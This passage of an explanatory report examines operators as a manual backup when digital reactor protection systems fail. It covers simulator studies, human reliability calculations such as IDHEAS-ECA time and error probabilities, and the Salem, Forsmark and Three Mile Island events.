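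In one of the more recent studies, from 2019, Kaarstad, Nystad and colleagues at Halden gave two crews five accident scenarios, one with sound instruments and four with missing or wrong readings. The crews detected the bad instruments in most scenarios. Usually somebody mentioned a suspicious reading to the whole crew, which then checked it against other readings. Sometimes an operator noticed that a reading stayed the same after an action that should have changed it, such as opening a valve.

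When a crew detected the fault, it was still delayed because it needed time to work out which reading was wrong. Crews that failed to detect the fault had difficulty forming an overall picture of the accident, and bad readings also led crews into incorrect procedures. Operators trusted the displays less after wrong readings than after missing ones. The study had only two crews, so it could not measure how often any of this happens, but it describes how an operator might come to suspect a display that looks normal.

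Checking one reading against another works only if the two are independent. Reising and Sanderson tested this with 44 college students who ran a simulated pasteurising plant and had to tell broken sensors from faults in the process. Some students had a sensor for every quantity on the display, while for others the computer calculated some quantities from the rest.

Suppose ten litres of water a minute flow into a tank and ten flow out, so the true level is steady, but the level sensor drifts upward as though the tank were gaining two litres a minute. If a separate meter measures the inflow, the operator sees ten litres in, ten litres out and a rising level, which is impossible. If the computer calculates the inflow from the level, the display shows twelve litres in, ten out and a rising level. These readings are consistent, so the operator has no reason to suspect the sensor.

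The students did best with a graphical display that showed such relationships and used a full set of sensors. They did worst with the same kind of display when it depended on calculated values. In three of the four groups, fewer than half the diagnoses were correct. Students on a simple simulation may do worse than licensed operators, but even an expert would not be able to find a contradiction that the computer had removed.

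On some displays, a single failed sensor can also make the whole plant look abnormal. In the 1990s, Moray and colleagues tested a display that joined readings from 35 sensors into a single curve, so that an operator could judge the state of the plant from its shape. It helped both novices and professional operators to detect and diagnose faults. But when one sensor failed, the shape became meaningless even though the plant was normal. On ordinary gauges, the other 34 readings would still have been usable. Moray and colleagues did not separately measure how much the failed sensor harmed performance.

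Smaller sensor errors also impair control. St-Cyr and Vicente had 20 engineering students control a simulated heating system with random noise in its sensors. As the noise increased, the students took longer to reach a steady state and controlled the system less smoothly. Students with the more elaborate display had to change their strategies more, because its graphical cues became less useful.

Besides having its own path from the sensors, it would help if the backup panel showed a few quantities that physically constrain one another, such as flow and level, so that operators could check the readings for consistency.

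### What reliable automation does to people

Experiments in other fields suggest that good automation can make its own failure harder to handle. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which reportedly combined 18 experiments, found that a higher degree of automation helped people while it worked but made them perform worse when it failed. This harm was reportedly most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

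A reactor protection system selects the action and carries it out, so on this evidence its failure should be among the harder ones for operators to take over from. The effect may differ in size for nuclear crews, who rehearse emergencies often. The crews at Halden practised their general emergency procedure at least ten times a year. But crews who rehearse accidents with the automatic protection working may still get little practice at noticing when it fails.

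Airline pilots face a related problem because the autopilot does most of their flying. In another study from 2014, Casner and colleagues reportedly tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display and recognising a failed instrument.

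That division resembles the one in the Halden results, although flying by hand takes continuous skill and starting a pump does not. Operators are unlikely to forget how to turn a switch, but they could lose the habit of checking whether the automatic system has done its job, and practice with the backup switch alone would not restore that habit. The NRC adds that when automation fails, staff may have to take over its tasks, which increases their workload and changes how they work together.

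### How much the counts can support

The experiments tested too few crews to estimate failure rates precisely. If half of 14 crews fail, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 77 percent. All four crews succeeded with the false flow meter in the US study, but the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 53 percent. The evidence for a difference between good and bad instruments is much stronger than the evidence for the failure rate with either.

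The counts also depend on the time limits, which in the tube-rupture scenarios came mainly from what the plant's trainers expected of a crew and were often stricter than the limits in a plant's risk model. A crew that took 26 minutes to isolate a steam generator failed by the study's definition but did not necessarily endanger the reactor. Liao and colleagues point out that crews often completed the task later and brought the accident under control. They also stress that the complex scenarios combined more difficulties than a real accident normally would.

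Other features of the experiments probably made the crews look better. The operators knew that something would go wrong, and the most important parts of the automatic protection generally worked. In the complex tube rupture, for example, the reactor tripped and the steam valves closed automatically. The crews had to cope with failed pumps and misleading readings, but they did not have to discover that the protection system had not acted.

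The exercises at Turkey Point and Limerick came closer to that situation. However, Turkey Point had just discovered its defect, and a large pipe break is hard to miss. The Limerick crew had no time limit for recovery. Neither test combined a short time limit with false readings that the crew had no reason to expect.

A more informative experiment would run the same accident with the protection system failing in different ways. Some crews would see blank screens, others frozen but plausible values, and others one division starting while the rest stayed idle. Researchers could then record when each crew first noticed the failure, reached the right diagnosis, and finished the action. Plants that rely on operators already have to include a range of digital failures in their full simulator tests, so future upgrades may provide some of this evidence, but outsiders can use it only if the owners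 publish the times.

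## Calculating the chance that operators act too late

Simulator tests with a few crews cannot show whether operators would fail once in ten emergencies or once in a thousand, but a plant's risk model needs a failure probability. Analysts estimate it using human reliability analysis. They divide an action into parts, estimate how likely a crew is to fail at each, and combine the results into a human error probability, the estimated chance that people will not perform the action correctly and in time.

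A crew can diagnose an accident correctly but run out of time to act, or misdiagnose it and take the wrong action with plenty of time left. Analysts now try to estimate these two kinds of failure separately, because extra time helps a slow crew but may do little for one that is sure of a wrong diagnosis.

### From one curve to two probabilities

Early time-reliability curves largely combined them. These curves plot the chance that a crew has not yet responded against the minutes since the first alarm. One curve in Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the NRC reportedly put the chance of a missed diagnosis at one in 10 after ten minutes, one in 100 after twenty and one in 1,000 after thirty. Researchers working for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US utilities' research body, later timed crews in plant simulators and published the results in 1990.

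A curve that depends only on time greatly underestimates the chance that operators act too late when they have an hour or more. Extra time doesn't help a crew that is waiting for a stuck gauge to fall, as some crews did at Halden.

The NRC's current method calculates two probabilities. Its latest edition, from October 2022, is the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, which replaced a 2020 version. *P*c is the chance that the crew makes a mistake although it has enough time. *P*t is the chance that a crew working correctly at a normal pace takes too long. The crew succeeds only if it avoids both, so the human error probability is

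1 − (1 − *P*c) × (1 − *P*t)

If *P*c is 2 percent and *P*t is 1 percent, the total is about 3 percent. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) mentions a different practice, in which analysts calculate one probability from the causes of error and another from a time curve, then take the larger. With the same inputs, that would give 2 percent.

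### The chance of a mistake

To find *P*c, the analyst identifies the critical tasks in an action and considers five ways a crew might fail at each. The crew might miss a signal, misunderstand it, make a bad decision, carry out the decision wrongly, or coordinate poorly with another team.

The starting probability for each kind of failure depends on how familiar the accident is, how complex the task is, and whether the crew has complete and reliable information. Seventeen other factors, such as training, staffing and the design of the displays, can then raise it. Each has a weight based on how much it increased error rates in experiments or operating records. When several factors apply, their effects add rather than multiply. For example, if the starting chance of misunderstanding is 0.5 percent, a poor display has a weight of 3, and distraction has a weight of 2, the multiplier is 1 + (3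 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 4, and the chance rises to 2 percent.

The analyst may reduce this figure if the crew would have a real opportunity to notice and correct its mistake. The NRC warns against counting the benefit of checking twice, because much of the data came from people who were already checking their own work or each other's.

### The chance of being late

*P*t is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. Both are uncertain. Crews differ in speed, and engineers cannot predict exactly how fast the plant will heat up. For every possible time available, the analyst takes the chance that a crew would need longer, weights it by how likely that time available is, and adds up the results:

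*P*t = P(*T*required > *T*available) = ∫ [1 − *F*(*t*)] *g*(*t*) d*t*

*F*(*t*) is the chance that a crew finishes within *t* minutes, and *g*(*t*) is the probability density of the time available.

The NRC recommends a lognormal distribution for the time required, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Its long upper tail allows for the few crews that take much longer than the rest. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tried four distributions on EPRI's simulator times and found that the lognormal fitted best.

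In the earlier invented example, a crew had 30 minutes to start an emergency feedwater pump, and the six crews that passed the simulator test had a median time of 12 minutes. Suppose crews in real accidents have the same median and a log standard deviation of 0.4, so that about two-thirds take between 8 and 18 minutes. If the time available is fixed at *A* minutes and the median time required is *M*, the chance of being late is

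*P*t = 1 − Φ(ln(*A*/*M*) / σ)

where σ is the log standard deviation and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With 30 minutes available, ln(30/12) is 0.916. Dividing by 0.4 gives 2.29, and about 1.1 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point. With 20 minutes available, the chance of being late is 10 percent. Losing a third of the time makes lateness about nine times as likely.

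If the time available is also lognormal, with a median of 30 minutes and a log standard deviation of 0.2, the combined log standard deviation is √(0.4² + 0.2²), or about 0.45. The chance of being late rises from 1.1 to 2.0 percent, even though neither median has changed.

The effect can be much larger when crews are consistent. In an NRC example, the median time required is 20 minutes and the median time available is 30. The chance of being late is 0.013 percent if the time available is fixed at 30 minutes and 0.29 percent if it follows a lognormal distribution. With a Weibull distribution, which in this example makes very short available times more likely, the chance is 2.5 percent, nearly 200 times the lowest figure. The NRC therefore warns that treating the time available as fixed understates *P*t. However, plants' risk documents commonly give only a single value for each time, and in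 *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, Chang (2024) recommends using fixed values of the time available until better guidance exists.

### How much crews vary

The analyst also has to choose a value for σ. If the analyst has only one estimate of the time required, the NRC suggests a log standard deviation of 0.28, based on EPRI's control-room timings. Crews' times may vary more when they work elsewhere in the plant.

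Chang, who works at the NRC, reports a wider spread in a preliminary analysis of simulator data, especially for actions that take less than about 20 minutes. For some actions in the EPRI experiments, the 95th percentile was as much as six times the median. For long actions, a factor of two seemed a reasonable upper limit. With a median of 12 minutes and 30 minutes available, the choice matters a great deal:

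| Log standard deviation | Time within which 95% of crews finish | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 (NRC default) | 19 minutes | 0.05% |
| 0.40 (the example) | 23 minutes | 1.1% |
| 0.42 (95th percentile twice the median) | 24 minutes | 1.5% |
| 1.09 (95th percentile six times the median) | 72 minutes | 20% |

The last row may overstate the problem. The timings include crews that first followed a wrong procedure and later returned to the right one, and the NRC's definition of *P*t excludes such crews. An analyst who uses the full spread for *P*t and then adds *P*c counts some mistakes twice. But leaving those crews out is safe only if *P*c accounts for the time they lost.

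A plant could instead estimate the spread from its own tests, but six crews are too few to do this reliably. The six invented times, from 10 to 17 minutes, give a log standard deviation of about 0.19 and a chance of acting too late below one in a million. That figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve at times far longer than the slowest crew's.

### When the same defect slows the crew

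The calculation so far is for a defect that stops the pumps but leaves the operators' information intact. If the defect also freezes some of the displays, and crews need a median of 24 minutes to work out what has happened, the chance that they act too late is 29 percent, given the same spread and 30 minutes available.

A defect can also reduce the time available. IDHEAS-ECA measures this time from when operators receive the cue to act. If the usual alarm fails and the next clear sign comes 10 minutes later, 20 of the 30 minutes remain.

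| Median time required | 30 minutes available | 20 minutes available |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes, sound displays | 1.1% | 10% |
| 24 minutes, misleading displays | 29% | 68% |

The failure that creates the need for a manual action also makes the action less likely to succeed, which analysts call dependence. Multiplying the chance of the digital failure by the 1.1 percent calculated for normal displays gives a result that is too low by a factor of about 26. The analyst has to use the chance of operator failure given that the digital failure has happened. If half of the plausible defects would spoil the displays, that chance is about 15 percent.

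Ordinary risk analysis could miss a digital failure that also corrupts the control-room displays. *Benefits and Lessons Learned from PRA / Operations Interface* (LaBarge, Ritter and Dolan, 2022) describes a 2021 workshop where a group of US plant owners brought risk analysts and operators together to look for unrealistic assumptions. The resulting advice was that analysts can generally assume control-room indications are accurate, except in fires, earthquakes and floods, where electrical failures could corrupt them. Digital common-cause failures should also be an exception whenever the failed equipment feeds the displays. The advice that the plant will usually respond as operators expect is also a poor fit for an accident in which the automatic protection has not acted.

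### Dependence between one action and the next

Analysts have more thoroughly studied dependence between human failures, in which one failure makes another likely. A crew that has misread an accident may fail at several actions for the same reason, just as one software error can disable four computers.

The traditional approach, from the 1983 handbook, has five levels of dependence. If the second action would fail 1 percent of the time on its own, the handbook's usual formulas put its chance of failing after a first failure at 1 percent for zero dependence, about 6 percent for low, about 15 percent for medium, about 50 percent for high and 100 percent for complete dependence.

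The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-DEP, replaces the levels with questions about how two actions are connected. The analyst checks whether they:

- involve the same function or system
- happen close together, or have cues that do
- fall to the same people
- take place in the same location
- use the same procedure

The analyst then assesses how the first failure would affect the second action, in as much detail as the available information allows. The NRC's *Research Information Letter Report* (2025) invited public comments on this guidance until 26 January 2026. According to Chang, the method covers only the effect of one failed action on later actions in the same accident. The analyst therefore has to include the effect of a failed digital system on the first action in *P*c and *P*t.

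Even when operators make no mistakes, one action can also reduce the time left for another. If a crew has 30 minutes for two tasks and spends 18 on the first, it has 12 left for the second. The NRC therefore tells analysts to consider how variation in the speed of earlier actions changes the time available for later ones.

EPRI's new method treats shared human error much as risk models treat common-cause failure of equipment. The analyst groups actions that could fail through the same misunderstanding and adds to the model a single event that makes them all fail. When the probabilities in a group are within a factor of ten and the actions share the same failure path, Thornsbury and colleagues give the shared event the lowest of those probabilities. Suppose the chance of a cognitive failure is 1 percent for one of two such actions and 3 percent for the other. If the failures were independent,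 both actions would fail about three times in 10,000. The shared event raises that to 1 percent, over 30 times as likely.

The method also allows for a crew that concentrates on the wrong problem. If the other causes of shared failure do not apply or give a negligible total, the analyst adds a chance of five in 10,000 when the crew has less than an hour to recover. With more than an hour, the figure is five in 100,000, because extra staff and the emergency support team can help the crew correct its priorities. In April 2026 peer reviewers found no fundamental flaw in the method, but asked for more documentation of the basis for choosing the groups.

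Operators at the 2021 workshop thought the old handbook exaggerated dependence. According to LaBarge and colleagues, they argued that crews usually do many things correctly between two failures, and that emergency procedures give them repeated chances to reassess the plant. This objection is fair when a crew has simply lost its place, but weaker when a false reading persists, because every reassessment starts from the same bad information.

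### From human error to plant risk

In a simple risk model, the yearly chance that an event leads to core damage through this route is

event frequency × probability of common-cause failure × human error probability

The last two terms must each be conditional on what has already happened. Suppose the invented plant loses its normal feedwater once in 100 years, and core damage follows if neither the digital system nor the crew starts a pump. With a *P*c of 2 percent, the human error probability is 3.1 percent with accurate displays and 30 percent with misleading ones. Keeping *P*c at 2 percent is optimistic in the second case, because unreliable information should raise it too.

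| Probability of common-cause failure | Sound displays | Misleading displays |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 310 in a million | 3,000 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 in a million | 3.0 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 in a million | 0.30 in a million |

If the chance of the digital failure is one in 1,000, the plant meets the NRC's limit of one in a million for added yearly risk when the displays are accurate, but not when they are misleading. If the digital failure is certain, as the NRC usually has analysts assume, operators alone cannot bring the risk low enough for an event this frequent.

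For a much rarer event, expected once in 100,000 years, assuming that the digital system is certain to fail gives the same results as the table's middle row, 0.31 and 3.0 in a million. This assumption removes the doubtful estimate of software failure from the calculation, but the result then depends heavily on the estimated chance that operators act too late, which is also doubtful.

### Can anyone estimate the software term?

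The NRC staff distrust estimates of the middle term because there is too little operating experience. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands would take about 3,000 demands without a failure. One hundred plants with identical systems, each with one real demand a year, would need 30 years to reach that number, and a rare accident could still present inputs that none of those demands had included.

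The Nuclear Energy Institute replied that piling one cautious assumption on another distorts the result. That is reasonable, but it does not supply the missing data. The institute and the NRC staff also disagreed about how widely the failure should spread in the model. The institute pointed out that most plant risk models do not include common-cause failures that cross from one system to another. The staff agreed that the industry standard does not specifically require including them at the usual level of detail, but said that if a digital upgrade combines functions from formerly separate systems, one failure could affect equipment in several of them. A model of the old plant may therefore leave out the most damaging effects of a defect in the new system.

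Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory have tried to fill the gap in work for the Department of Energy, documented in *Quantitative Risk Analysis of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (Bao, Shorthill and colleagues, 2021). One result is a method called BAHAMAS, which *A novel approach for software reliability analysis* applies to a digital reactor trip system. BAHAMAS assumes that software failures trace back to human errors during development, and uses human reliability analysis to estimate those errors. A Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain causes to their effects, relates the quality of the development work to the software's reliability. The analyst can also compare that quality with that of similar existing systems.

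The approach lets an analyst make an estimate before a system has any failure record. Wang, Shorthill and colleagues have since combined it with common-cause modelling in an online tool, intended partly for early design work (*A Web-Based Tool for Quantitative Risk Assessment of Digital I&C Systems*). But with BAHAMAS, both the software term and the operator term rest on human reliability analysis. The estimate also has to allow for reviewers who miss the same thing as the designer, as happened at Turkey Point.

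Diverse programs may still share defects because their developers made the same mistakes. *An approach to modeling postulated software common cause failures* extends BAHAMAS to cover this case. The extension could help a designer compare two arrangements even if the absolute probabilities are inaccurate. Checking those probabilities is much harder because, as *Analyzing Hardware and Software Common Cause Failures* notes, failure data for redundant software is sparse, whereas hardware has reliability databases.

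### How well the human estimates match real crews

The Halden tube-rupture times allow a rough check of the late-action formula. The median was 15 minutes in the plain version and about 26 in the complex one. An analyst who used the plain median and the NRC's default spread would expect about 3 percent of crews to miss the complex version's 25-minute limit, but half of the crews missed it. With the complex median, the formula gives 56 percent.

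The second figure uses a median taken from the same crews it describes, so it is not an independent prediction. But it suggests that the shape of the curve was a smaller problem than predicting how much the missing radiation signals and the second accident would slow the crews down.

Analysts in the Halden study, whose predictions for the same task often differed by a factor of 30 or more, used methods older than IDHEAS-ECA. The NRC developed its new methods partly to reduce such disagreement, but they still leave much to judgement. Chang reports that NRC analysts who tried IDHEAS-ECA on actions in the agency's risk models were unsure when they could leave out failures of understanding and decision-making. They also had trouble choosing levels on the ten-point scales for some factors. The NRC (2025) working group recommended improvements to the method and its guidance, and the agency has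 been preparing a more detailed desktop guide.

Data from training simulators may improve the estimates. In one exercise that Chang describes, a cooling-water pump tripped when no other alarms were showing, and one of the 14 crews failed to notice. Across the NRC's simulator database, crews that missed a signal had mostly been relying on their own awareness, without a procedure to direct them to it. Risk models typically assume that crews have such a procedure. An estimate based on that assumption would be too low for a protection system that fails silently, unless a procedure tells operators to check that each automatic action has happened and they have a working display to check it on.

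## Real events in which operators stood in for failed protection

At Salem in 1983 and Forsmark in 2006, a single cause disabled several pieces of protective equipment at once, and operators did by hand what the automatic equipment had failed to do. Unlike crews in a simulator, they had no warning. Worn mechanical parts caused the failure at Salem, and an electrical disturbance caused the one at Forsmark. Neither failure came from software, but the records show in some detail which controls and displays the fault did not affect. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the automatic protection worked, but the operators turned much of it down.

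### Salem: one switch, two coils

The Salem plant in New Jersey has two pressurised water reactors. At Unit 1, the electricity that held up the control rods ran through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would drop the rods.

Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage trip attachment had a powered coil that held a latch in place. To trip the reactor, the protection system cut power to the coil. The latch was then meant to free a lever, which would lift a bar and open the breaker. The other device, the shunt coil, moved the bar directly when it received power.

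At Salem, automatic trip signals went only to the undervoltage attachment, while the manual switch also operated the shunt coil. Dircks (1983), in *Salem Restart Status Report*, explained to the commissioners that NRC rules did not require the shunt coil to be safety-grade and that the plant's safety analysis did not rely on it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 1982 | A breaker on Unit 2 fails a routine test |
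| 6 January 1983 | Unit 2 trips, but one of its two breakers stays closed |
| Later in January | Workers clean, lubricate and readjust the undervoltage attachments on Unit 1 |
| 20 February | Both Unit 1 breakers work properly |
| 22 February | Both fail to open on an automatic signal, at 20 percent power |
| 25 February | Both fail again, at 12 percent power |
| 26 February | Plant staff discover that the breakers had also failed on the 22nd |

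On 22 February the operators saw the water level in the steam generators falling quickly and tripped the reactor by hand. According to the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983), this was about three seconds after the automatic signal had failed to open the breakers. Because the reactor shut down, nobody had an obvious reason to ask which signal had caused the shutdown, and the plant started up again.

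Three days later the water level fell too low again. According to a second *Licensee Event Report* (1983), 25 seconds passed before the operators used the manual trip on the control console. In *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), issued the same day, the NRC put the delay at about 30 seconds and wrote that it could not tell whether the manual or the automatic signal had tripped the reactor on the 22nd. The next day, questions from an NRC team led the plant's staff to re-examine a computer printout of the earlier event, which showed that the automatic trip had failed then too.

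The operators acted so quickly on 22 February that they hid the failure they were making up for. *Fission Stories #106*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, recounts that workers did not realise the breakers had failed, although both control-room indications and computer data showed it. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine until then, for starting the plant with the breakers in that state. A plant that relies on a human backup therefore needs someone to check, after every trip, whether the automatic signal worked.

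### Why the manual trip worked

Investigators found that friction had stopped the undervoltage attachments from working. Lifting the bar in a new breaker normally took 20 to 28 ounces of force, and Westinghouse, the manufacturer, gave 31 as the maximum. One of the six Salem breakers that investigators measured needed 38. A worn attachment also delivered less force than a new one, so it might not have opened a stiff breaker.

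Dircks thought the most probable cause was wear from frequent use, made worse by poor maintenance. Westinghouse had recommended regular cleaning and lubrication since 1974, after a breaker failed a test at another plant. Salem's staff had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them. When they did some maintenance in January 1983, they did not follow Westinghouse's latest recommendations, although a Westinghouse representative supervised part of the job. The work orders listed the maintenance as unrelated to safety.

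Single breakers had already failed at Salem and at four other plants. Routine tests revealed some of these failures, and none kept a reactor from tripping automatically, because only one of the two breakers in series was affected. The failures pointed to a weakness that every such breaker shared, but because they did no harm, they may have been easier to treat as isolated faults.

The manual trip worked on 25 February because the shunt coil did not depend on the sticking latch. In the NRC's current terms, the operators' signal reached the breaker downstream of the part that had failed. If the switch had operated only the undervoltage attachment, the manual trip would probably have failed too, even with equally alert operators.

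But both paths acted on the same bar in the same breaker. A jammed bar could have disabled both, much as a defect in Limerick's interface modules could block commands from both of its protection systems.

The NRC told plants with this type of breaker to test the undervoltage function separately, within 24 hours unless they had done so recently. An ordinary manual trip could have hidden a seized undervoltage attachment, because a working shunt coil can still open the breaker. In March 1983, other plants reported slow or failed breakers to the NRC, several of them found in tests. At Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, two of the eight breakers on one reactor took about six seconds to open.

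Salem's new attachments had to pass 25 trips before installation and ten more afterwards. By the formula given earlier for tests without a failure, 35 successes rule out only failure rates above about 8 percent. They are also weak evidence of how an attachment will work after years of wear. The utility also agreed to a longer test, in which it would trip one breaker 2,000 times, 1,000 with each device.

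Engineers later connected the automatic signal to the shunt coil too, as the NRC noted in its analysis of the two events. This gave the automatic trip the second path that had made the manual trip work, so the plant depended less on an operator noticing that the first path had failed.

### The rule on failure to trip

In an anticipated transient without scram, a fairly common disturbance occurs and the reactor fails to trip (scram). The NRC was already working on a rule for such events when Salem's breakers failed. In *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* (July 1983), Minogue recommended requiring better systems either for shutting down the reactor or for limiting the damage if it kept running. His office had worked on the proposal with the NRC's Salem task force.

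The final rule, which What is Nuclear's *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event* dates to 1984, is section 50.62 of the NRC's regulations. Its demands depend on the type of reactor:

- Every pressurised water reactor needs equipment, separate from and different to the normal trip system, that automatically starts emergency feedwater and stops the turbine.
- Pressurised water reactors built by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox also need a second, diverse way to trip.
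- Boiling water reactors need another means of inserting the rods, an automatic trip of the pumps that circulate water through the core, and a system for injecting boron.

Limerick meets this rule with equipment that inserts the rods by another route and stops the circulation pumps. Because Salem's reactors came from Westinghouse, the rule required them to keep removing heat if the chain reaction continued, but not to have a second trip system.

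Operators succeeded at Salem both times, but the NRC chose automatic equipment for most of these tasks. That choice makes sense for a failure at full power, because a reactor would heat up much faster during a 25-second delay than Salem's did at 20 percent power or less.

The task force had also proposed a diverse trip system for Westinghouse reactors. According to an NRC record, W. Kerr asked at a meeting on the task force's report how this fix matched the problem. The task force had blamed the failure on poor maintenance and management. Kerr also saw no convincing estimate of how reliable the existing trip systems were or how reliable the NRC wanted them to be.

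Kerr's objection is reasonable, because a plant that neglects one set of breakers can neglect a second system too. But better maintenance would have protected Salem only against failures that maintenance staff can find. A second path gives some protection whatever disabled the first, as long as the plant maintains it.

### Forsmark: half the backup power and many of the displays

Forsmark 1 is a boiling water reactor on Sweden's east coast. On 25 July 2006, a short circuit in the switchyard outside sent large voltage swings into the plant. The reactor disconnected from the grid and tripped automatically, but part of its emergency power system failed.

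Each of the reactor's four divisions had a diesel generator and an uninterruptible power supply. The uninterruptible supply feeds important equipment from a battery when the normal supply falters. One converter turns alternating current into direct current to charge the battery, and a second turns the direct current back into alternating current. If the first converter shuts off, the battery can still feed the second. But in two of the four uninterruptible supplies, according to the European Nuclear Society, the second converter shut off before the protection on the first could act, so their batteries could no longer feed the equipment.

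The instruments that measured the speed of two diesels drew power from the same two units. Without these instruments, the diesels could not take over automatically. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the diesels failed to start, though other accounts can be read to mean that they started but did not connect.

A wiring error removed another source of power. An installer had connected the phases of the main generator's low-frequency protection in the wrong order, so it did not open the generator's breakers in time. Opening them would have brought in an alternative 70-kilovolt supply. As a result, part of the internal power network in two of the four divisions was without power for about 22 minutes, according to Modern Power Systems, until operators switched the supply manually from the control room.

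The crew had difficulty supervising the plant because many readings disappeared when two divisions lost power, according to Sweden's official rating of the event, reproduced by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy. One disturbance had disabled both protective equipment and some of the displays that operators needed to deal with the loss of that equipment, as in the earlier feedwater example with misleading displays.

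The core stayed covered because the other two divisions still had power and could supply more than enough cooling. No pipe had broken, so the reactor was not losing coolant quickly. The crew therefore had no close deadline when it took 22 minutes to act, and the event is not evidence that a crew could work faster if it had to. At that pace, an action due within ten minutes, like some of those at Limerick, would have come far too late.

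The Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate (SKI) concluded in a preliminary investigation that the operators handled the event correctly. The event's rating was raised from level 1 to level 2 on the international scale, which runs to 7, because two power supplies had failed from a common cause. SKI reported in *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007) that no radioactive material escaped. It still put the plant under special supervision and refused to begin reviewing a planned increase in reactor power during that time.

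The Nordic power exchange Nord Pool (2006) told the market that SKI required changes to both the automatic systems and the operators' equipment before the reactors could restart. The owner had to secure the supply to the diesels and make the battery-backed network withstand larger voltage swings. It also had to keep the control-room displays working after a loss of power and let operators control the plant's gas turbine from the control room. The last two changes help operators see what has failed and use another source of power.

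The design weaknesses could exist at other plants, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of Country Regulatory Response to the Forsmark-1 Event 25 July 2006* (2011). The agency had set up an international group in 2008 to study defence in depth in electrical systems.

Swedish operators again had to restore emergency power by hand on 30 May 2013, reportedly at Forsmark 3. The plant had lost two of the three phases of its outside supply, a condition its safety analysis had not covered, and cooling for the fuel stopped. According to the account reproduced by the Laka Foundation, operators started one diesel generator and disconnected the faulty supply at 10:15, and cooling resumed two minutes later. They started a second generator at 10:20 and a third at 10:26.

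The water in the fuel pool warmed by only one degree Celsius and would have taken more than 30 hours to start boiling. This is the easiest kind of case for a human backup, because the crew had a day to spare and the diesels worked once somebody started them. The event also shows why a flexible backup is worth having, since the automatic equipment could not deal with a fault that its designers had not analysed.

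### Three Mile Island: operators who cut back the cooling

On 28 March 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor tripped automatically, and a relief valve opened to limit the pressure. The valve then stuck open, and coolant escaped through it.

A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open, not the valve's position.

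Emergency injection started automatically, as designed. Steam forming in other parts of the system was pushing water up into the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, while the reactor itself ran short. No gauge measured the water level in the reactor, and the operators took the rising level in the pressuriser to mean that the reactor had plenty of water. Their training had also taught them to avoid filling the pressuriser completely, so they sharply reduced the injection.

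The operators reportedly did not close the block valve behind the stuck relief valve for more than two hours. By then the fuel was seriously damaged or close to it, and a large part of the core eventually melted.

The Halden crews that saw a leaking relief valve shown as "closed" were misled in a similar way, but they had only five minutes. The Three Mile Island crew had far longer, but the extra time did not help while the operators kept the same explanation. Someone who had just come on shift reportedly prompted the closing of the block valve, which suggests that a person who did not share the crew's first explanation could question it more easily.

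At Three Mile Island, the operators had working controls. They could have left the injection running, and they could have closed the block valve from the control room at any time. Operators who can start emergency equipment by hand can usually stop it too, so a plant that gives them more control over its protection also has to guard against their mistakes. A case for human backup that counts Salem and Forsmark but leaves out Three Mile Island is incomplete, because operators can also make a plant less safe.

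### How often digital systems have failed together

None of these three events involved a software defect. To find out how common such failures are, researchers have searched the reports that plants file. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026), by Liu and Ma at Idaho National Laboratory, reviews the main searches and adds two new ones.

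EPRI, the utilities' research body, found 504 digital events at US plants from 1987 to 2006 and could fully evaluate 322 of them. A later search by Brookhaven National Laboratory, covering January 2005 to May 2016, began with 618 reports, of which 97 concerned digital systems.

A third source is an international exchange of data on common-cause failures of all kinds, run under the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. It covers about 48 percent of the world's nuclear units. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) gives its latest counts.

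| Source | Digital events | Common-cause findings |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI, safety systems | 49 | 27 common defects; no actual failure of a whole system; one potential one from software |
| EPRI, other systems | 273 | 77 common defects |
| Brookhaven, all systems | 97 | 18 potential or confirmed common-cause failures |
| International data exchange | 10, all common-cause | 5 complete, none partial |

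The counts use different definitions. EPRI defines a "common defect" as a weakness present in several redundant channels, whether or not it disabled them together. More than half of the safety-system events involved a common defect. No whole safety system failed in those events, probably partly because nothing triggered the defect in every channel at once.

The one potential software failure in the safety systems EPRI reviewed was a flaw in an automatic self-test that could have blocked safety injection signals. This description matches the Turkey Point sequencers. EPRI judged that operators would have compensated manually, so even the reassuring interpretation of this case depends on operators as the backup.

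In the international exchange, a failure is complete if every redundant component in a group failed at the same time from a shared cause, and partial if at least two but not all did. The database also includes cases where components were only degraded. Five of the ten digital events were complete and none was partial, so the other five must have been less severe. The exchange counts groups of similar components in one system at one plant, which may be one reason it contains complete failures while EPRI found none at the level of a whole system. The exchange also covers more countries and later years.

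Chatri and colleagues report the ten digital events over 59 group-years, where one group-year is one group of components observed for one year. That is about one event every six group-years, compared with one every 95 for all types of equipment. However, 59 group-years is a tiny sample, and the digital rate would be too high if countries first submitted systems in which they already knew of a failure. Chatri and colleagues plan to use the digital events mainly for lessons about design and operation.

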